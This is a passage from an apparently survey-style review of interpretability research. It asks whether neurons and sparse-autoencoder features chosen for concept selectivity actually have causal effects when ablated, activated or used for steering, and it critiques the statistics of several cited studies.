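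*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* examined the same question with two rankings in a larger group of models. For each language, Chinese and English, the researchers used 32 sentences to select neurons and another 12 to measure the effect of setting those neurons to zero. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the average surprisal per token (the negative log of its probability) rose by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one.

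The English neurons were much less specific. Removing them hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, and in Llama-3.1-70B it hurt Chinese more. This is possibly because the neurons that matter most for English text are also needed for processing every language.

The researchers repeated the test in nine of the models, this time ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the languages. The Chinese neurons now had a specific effect in seven of the nine models, and so did the English neurons. By these counts, the asymmetry between the languages disappeared, though the paper describes it as reversed. Either way, whether English looks localisable depends on how the neurons are ranked.

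This result suggests that estimated effects are not always a better guide than activations. Ranking by activation difference did better than ranking by gradient for English, though it worked less reliably for Chinese. The result is also more favourable to selectivity than CRANE's, probably because ranking by the difference in activation size favours neurons that respond strongly, whereas LAPE does not.

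The audit also measured how much selection inflates the scores of individual neurons. In one representative model, the most selective neurons for a set of concepts had a standardised difference of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the score on new sentences was lower than that of meaningless pseudo-concepts. An experimenter who ablates neurons chosen this way may therefore be testing some that were never very selective.

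### The most informative neuron and the most important one

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, asked whether a correlational score and ablation identify the same neuron. They gave five models from the Qwen and Gemma families a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two, so the models only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

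They first used ablation to find the attention heads that matter for this task, and kept between one and nine heads per model. A "neuron" in their study is one dimension of such a head's output. For the causal ranking, they set each neuron to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell. For the correlational ranking, they used information gain:

IG = H(Y) − Σ P(b) · H(Y | b)

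Here Y is the type of prompt (a request for network information or an ordinary arithmetic question), H is entropy in bits, and b is one of eight equal-sized bins of the neuron's activation. If half of the prompts are of each type, H(Y) is 1 bit. A neuron then scores the full 1 bit if its four highest bins contain only network prompts and its four lowest contain only arithmetic, and 0 if every bin contains an even mixture.

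The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In that model, the neuron alone identified network prompts as well as the whole group of heads did, with an ROC area of 1.000. In another model, the heads together again reached 1.000, but the neuron with the largest ablation effect reached only 0.665.

Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons in a head carry the same information, so removing any one of them has little effect. Some of the disagreement could also arise because these prompts are easy to distinguish from arithmetic. Almost any neuron that responds to the record, the question or the topic will separate the two, so many neurons may score close to 1 bit, and tiny differences would then decide which one ranks first. Comparing the two rankings over all neurons would better show how closely information gain follows causal effect.

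The single-neuron detectors also transferred poorly to an independent dataset. They did worse than chance in three of the five models, while detectors built on whole heads kept an ROC area of at least 0.971. A neuron that looks perfectly selective on one dataset can therefore tend to rank examples in the wrong order on another.

### Ten features for ten names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, makes the strongest claim against selectivity, which is that among highly selective features, the more selective ones have smaller effects. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the name-copying task that Gong and colleagues also used, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once.

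Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the layer 9 residual stream at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, he looked for features that were active when the name was the correct answer but not when it was the repeated name. The ten most selective features each corresponded to a different name, and their mean activations in the two roles differed by 28 to 48 units.

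He removed each feature's contribution and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. On prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, the margin fell from 3.77 by an average of 0.67. On other prompts it hardly changed. This part of the study supports selectivity, since each feature affected the name its activations indicated and almost nothing else.

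Removing fifteen selective features together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task but that the model has other ways to solve it.

The evidence for those other ways is weaker than it looks, because the ten leading features concern ten different names and each affects only the prompts for its own name. Removing all ten therefore removes little more than one relevant feature on any given prompt. If a feature contributes 0.67 to a margin of 3.7, losing it should rarely change the answer, whether or not the model has a backup. Testing for backups would require removing several features that support the same name.

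Munigety tried eight names that were not in the training prompts, such as Anna, Peter and Lucy. For each name, the most active feature was one of three outside the ten leading features. One of these three was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. None of the three ranked among the most selective features on the original names, so a list based on those names would have omitted them.

Removing the features had less effect when the prompts were reworded, even though the features still responded strongly. Munigety replaced the original sentence with one of the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". Mean activations were 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before, but removing a feature lowered the margin by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 on the original wording. For the feature that responded to "Sid", the reduction fell from 0.85 to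 0.08.

The model still handled the new wording well. Its average margin fell only from 3.73 to 3.22, and the attention head that contributes most to the answer was almost as important as before. Changing only the places and objects in the prompts also made little difference to the features' effects (0.79). Because the autoencoder was trained on only one sentence pattern, its features may have captured less of what the later layers use when the pattern changed. Measuring a feature's activation on new text doesn't show whether its causal effect carries over.

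### Does higher selectivity go with smaller effects?

The claim about selectivity and effect rests on a correlation of −0.56 across the ten features. Munigety measured selectivity here as a ratio, the mean activation when the name is the answer divided by the mean activation when it is the repeated name. He obtained these values:

| Name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in margin when removed |
|---|---|---|
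| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

With only ten features, a correlation of −0.56 has a p-value of about 0.09, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The rank correlation, which ignores how extreme the ratios are, is weaker at −0.41.

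Munigety writes that the three features with the highest ratios have the three smallest effects, but his table contradicts this. Dan has the lowest ratio of the ten features, so it is the least selective, yet its effect of 0.41 is among the three smallest. Adam has one of the three highest ratios and a larger effect of 0.52.

The negative correlation comes entirely from Sid, Eve and Adam. Among the other seven features, the correlation between ratio and effect is +0.49, though seven points are too few to establish a positive relationship either.

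The ratio is a poor measure when its denominator is close to zero. A feature that averages 40 in one role and 4 in the other has a ratio of 10. If the second average were 0.125, the ratio would be 320, but the difference between the averages would grow only from 36 to 39.9. Sid's ratio of 321.5 therefore mostly shows that the feature barely activates when Sid is the repeated name. All ten features have fairly similar mean differences, so the correlation is not evidence about the mean-difference score.

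The measured effects are also unstable. Removing the Sid feature lowers the margin by 0.34 in the table but by 0.85 in the baseline for the rewording test, even though both measurements used the original wording. Replacing 0.34 with 0.85 in the table changes the correlation from −0.56 to −0.09.

Even a reliable negative correlation among these ten features would not show how selectivity relates to the effect of ablation across all 1,024. The ten are the most selective, and the relationship within such a narrow group can differ from the overall one. For example, height may be a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players, even though tall people are far more likely to become professionals. A better test would ablate features from the whole range of selectivity, score them by mean difference, and repeat each ablation on several samples of prompts.

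## Activating selective neurons to change a model's output

Removing a neuron and activating it can give very different impressions of how much it matters. Antverg and Belinkov changed the grammar of many words by shifting neurons whose removal had almost no effect. They intervened on one word at a time, but an experimenter can also hold the selected neurons at a high value while the model writes a longer text, then look for the concept in the result. The test usually runs like this:

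1. Collect sentences with and without the concept, and score every neuron for selectivity.
2. Take the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. Compute each neuron's typical activation on the sentences with the concept.
4. Give the model an unrelated opening, such as "Once upon a time", and hold the k neurons at their typical values while it continues the text.
5. Measure how often the concept appears and how fluent the text is.
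6. Repeat with other values of k and with random neurons.

Fluency matters because a model that outputs only the word "bird" would get a perfect score for mentioning birds. Researchers usually measure fluency by the perplexity of the text under a second model. Perplexity can miss repetition, since a long run of the same word is easy to predict, so counting repeated words also helps.

If activating the selected neurons makes the concept appear in the output more often than activating random neurons does, the selected neurons are to some degree sufficient to produce the concept. They may still not be necessary, because the model might normally use other neurons to produce it.

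### Expert units

The test goes back to *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which adapted it from work on image generators. The researchers built 1,641 concepts from sentences in which one keyword has a labelled dictionary sense. Most concepts compare sentences that contain the keyword with sentences that don't, and 297 compare two senses of the same word. They ranked units by the average precision of each unit's maximum activation over the sentence, and called the best ones "expert units".

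Researchers searched 414,720 units in the attention and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 large, then forced the units most selective for "bird" while the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time". With 40 units forced, the text was about treasures and a horse. With 60, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, it described ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units forced, or 0.048% of the total, the output degenerated into repeating "bird". Forcing the units for one sense of "lead" produced text about a race, and forcing those for the other sense produced text about metals.

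These single examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) measured it for gender in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 medium 1,037 openings about people in various occupations, such as "The nurse said that", and generated 100 continuations of each at every level of forcing. They wanted to know how many "woman" or "man" units they had to force before the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

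The median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". The text also stayed more fluent than with two other methods of control, FUDGE and PPLM, which adjust the model's output probabilities and its internal states respectively:

| Method | Perplexity, "woman" | Perplexity, "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

Forcing the units changed the pronouns without making the model write "woman" or "man" much more often than usual, which suggests that the units influence something broader than the word used to find them. With FUDGE, by contrast, the probability of the keyword rose above 0.9.

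Occupations with a stronger initial bias needed more forced units to balance the pronouns. The correlation between initial bias and number of units was −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man" (the signs differ because the bias runs in opposite directions). The forced units therefore seem to act in addition to the model's existing preference, which they must offset.

The researchers checked the ranking with only two openings, one about a nurse and one about a doctor. They forced the top 30 units, then the next 30, and so on, and compared these groups with ten random sets of 30. The top group had the largest effect on the pronoun, and groups further down the list tended to have smaller effects. But the effect rose again for units ranked 91 to 120 with one opening and 121 to 150 with the other, so some units with mediocre scores were effective. The check also favours selective units, because their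 activations on concept sentences are unusually high, so forcing tends to move them further from their normal values.

The "typical value" in these experiments is also higher than the name suggests. It is the neuron's maximum value in each sentence, averaged over sentences, and the experimenter holds the neuron there throughout the text. The imaginary neuron that takes the value 10 on the word "law" and 0 elsewhere has a typical value of 10. Forcing it to that value gives the later layers the signal for "law" at every token, when an ordinary legal sentence might contain it once. The model's response may therefore greatly exaggerate the neuron's normal effect, though it does show what effect the neuron can have.

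Activating expert units can introduce a concept into the text, but Suau and colleagues report that setting the units to zero did not effectively remove the concept. The units therefore don't seem to be necessary for the model to write about it.

### Changing a probe's reading and changing the answer

An intervention can also change what a probe reads from a model's activations without changing the model's answer much. *Psychological Concept Neurons* measured both effects on 60 personality statements, asking the model to name the trait each one described.

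To push the model towards a trait, the researchers set the units selective for it to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about that trait. To push it away from the correct trait, they set the units selective for that trait to the 1st percentile of their activations on the other statements. They counted how often the label changed to the target trait and how often it changed to another wrong trait, which they call spillover.

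The probe experiments changed the activations of the top 30% of units in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the probe was most accurate. Activating the target trait's units moved many readings to the target with little spillover. Suppressing the correct trait's units mostly scattered the readings among the other traits. Doing both worked best, with success rates above 80% for some traits.

The model's own answers were harder to change. Forcing the top 30% of units across the whole model moved at most about half of the answers to the target, and the effect was small for conscientiousness and open-mindedness. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "extraversion" instead. Forcing units only in layer 16 had almost no effect on the answers, although the same intervention had worked well on the probe.

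The probe's reading is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, with weights chosen to separate the traits. Setting the activations of neurons in that layer that separate the same traits is therefore very likely to change the reading. The model's answer also depends on how later layers process those activations, and those layers may use other information about the statement. A shift in a probe's reading is weak evidence that a set of neurons controls the model's behaviour.

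Even the shift in the answers doesn't show that selectivity picked the right units. Thirty per cent of the model's feed-forward neurons is about 138,000, compared with the 15 or so that balanced the pronouns in GPT-2. Forcing all of a model's units to their values on statements about extraversion would probably make it answer "extraversion", regardless of how the units were ranked. Forcing a random 30% of units to the same percentiles would separate the effect of selection from the effect of copying in so many values. Testing on new statements would also help, because the researchers used the same 60 statements to select the units, set their values and measure the effect.

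### Selection rules under amplification

Applying the same intervention to neurons chosen by different selection rules tests the rules more directly. In the ablation experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the deviation and margin scores found neurons that specifically affected one emotion, while the firing rate and entropy scores did not reliably find such neurons. Zhao and colleagues also amplified the same neurons by multiplying their activations by a number greater than 1. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on recordings of the emotion whose neurons they amplified and on recordings of other emotions.

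| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | +0.1 / 0.0 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | +0.4 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 |
| Deviation | +2.5 / −0.3 | +2.3 / −0.7 | +3.0 / −0.4 |
| Margin | +2.7 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −0.4 | +3.4 / −0.7 |

Amplifying random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The deviation and margin scores again did best in all three models, so the neurons they select can be used to weaken or strengthen the model's tendency to name a particular emotion.

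The intervention made the models more inclined to give one answer, which is what it should do if the neurons promote that answer. The gains don't mean that the models became better at recognising emotions, because a gain of 2.7 points on one emotion and a loss of 0.6 on each of the other four almost cancel out.

Amplifying these neurons also has much smaller effects than ablating them. One likely reason is that multiplying an activation close to zero barely changes it. Amplification can strengthen an existing response to anger, but it can't create one as setting the activation to a fixed value can.

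Zhao and colleagues also amplified the neurons for all emotions at once, to test whether this would improve recognition without a chosen target emotion. Doubling these activations raised accuracy from 59.5% to 61.6% for Audio Flamingo 3 on one dataset, but lowered it from 57.4% to 53.2% for Kimi-Audio on another. The researchers suggest that the groups of neurons may compete with one another.

### Hallucination neurons and the question of location

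Even a set of neurons that detects a behaviour and affects it may be one of many sets that would do both equally well. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* for "H-Neurons", a small set that Gao and colleagues (2025) linked to false answers.

Two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, answered each question ten times. The researchers kept the questions whose ten answers were all correct or all wrong, and trained a probe to distinguish the two groups using the contributions of 348,160 feed-forward neurons. A penalty on the probe's weights during training set nearly all of them to zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights were the H-Neurons.

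In Gemma, detection worked well on general trivia, where nine neurons reached an ROC area of 0.81, and on biomedical questions, where eight reached 0.97. It was weaker on web questions, where four neurons reached only 0.63.

The researchers then set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured how often the model answered correctly. The last column gives the accuracy after intervening on random neurons from the same layers.

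| Model and questions | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Suppressing the H-Neurons made a statistically significant difference in both models compared with leaving them unchanged, but that test doesn't compare them with random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by only one point more than suppressing random neurons did. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the H-Neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

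If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate, but accuracy fell. It also fell after doubling, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out general damage because they did not test other abilities.

They also tested whether these particular neurons are the unique location of the signal, and the results were clearly negative:

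- **Correlation:** 19 of 22 H-Neurons in Gemma correlated strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with at least one neuron outside the selected set.
- **Resampling:** when the researchers repeated the selection on resampled training data, two selections typically shared about six out of ten neurons on the trivia questions.
- **Another penalty:** a probe whose penalty spreads weight over similar neurons ranked few of the H-Neurons at the top. The overlap was 10% for trivia, 25% for biomedical questions and zero for web questions.
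- **Other datasets:** the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared in all three sets.

Redundancy among neurons explains the first three results. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a probe that has to keep most weights at zero needs only one of them, and small differences in the data decide which one. The probe trained on web questions reached an ROC area of 0.81 on the biomedical questions although the two sets of selected neurons did not overlap, so different neurons can evidently carry much the same information.

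Cavus and colleagues propose that future work test uniqueness more directly by intervening on the correlated neurons that the probe left out. If these had the same effect on the answers, the neurons the probe selected would have no special causal role.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Sparse autoencoder features, like neurons, have separate weights for input and output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Selecting a feature by its activations uses only the encoder, but artificially activating it to change the model's output relies on the decoder.

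Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score the two sides separately. They first work out which tokens a feature promotes, by comparing its output vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary and keeping the twenty closest matches. They then collect the tokens that activate the feature most in up to 100 sentences. The input score is

S_in = (top activating tokens that are among the twenty) / (all top activating tokens)

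For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly activate the feature. They find the highest-ranked of the twenty tokens in the model's predictions, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

S_out = P with the feature activated − P without it

Gemma 2, the model family they studied, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token that is at all likely under the model. The output score is therefore nearly equal to the rise in that token's probability.

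They computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer, 2,600 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 in the 9-billion one. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A few features scored high on both, but instead of the expected word, these often promoted words that go with it. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

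A feature with a low input score can still be selective. One feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0, so its most activating tokens are not forms of "hair". It might still activate reliably on the words just before "hair", and its mean difference between sentences with and without "hair" could then be large. The results show that the tokens that activate a feature are a poor guide to the tokens it promotes, but not that selective features can't affect the output.

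A feature with a low output score can also affect the text in a way the score doesn't measure. One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues activated it moderately, the model wrote about a teacher, and with strong activation it repeated "school". They count the text about a teacher as no effect because it contains no form of "primary". But the model seems to have continued as if it had just read "primary", which is how Suau and colleagues expect their expert units to work.

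### The gain from selecting by output

To test whether the output score helps with steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's twenty tokens appeared in each. The average was about 0.5–0.6 across all features, but 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't help. Some of the gain arises because the score and the outcome both measure how strongly a feature promotes the same twenty tokens.

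AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because it rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the combined ratings for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
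| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold gain by comparing its selected features with the ratings that AxBench reported. But Arad and colleagues got higher ratings than AxBench even without selection. Compared with their own ratings without selection, the ratings with selection were 1.9 times as high in layer 20 and 1.2 times as high in layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept. The remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards, which would make the comparison with other methods too favourable.

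*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the features with the best activation statistics is not the best way to steer. It suggests adding features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the concept, because these tend to steer about equally well.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why activation statistics can fail here even with unlimited text. If two neurons always activate together on natural text, for example, it is impossible to tell from that text which of them the output depends on. More generally, they prove that unless something else is known about how the models compute their outputs, two models can agree on all natural text and still respond differently to an intervention.

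A gradient supplies that missing information. In tests on four language models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe scored low partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong answer.

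They also tried to pick the feature with the largest steering effect from a list of candidates. The gradient identified it in 16 of 28 cases, the activation-based statistic that had produced the list in 3, and the probe's weight in 1. These tests forced each feature by an amount based on its highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the gradient's prediction was usually off by more than half of the actual effect, so the effect of strong forcing still has to be measured directly. The choice of prompts also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering intervention pushed some outputs opposite to the intended direction.
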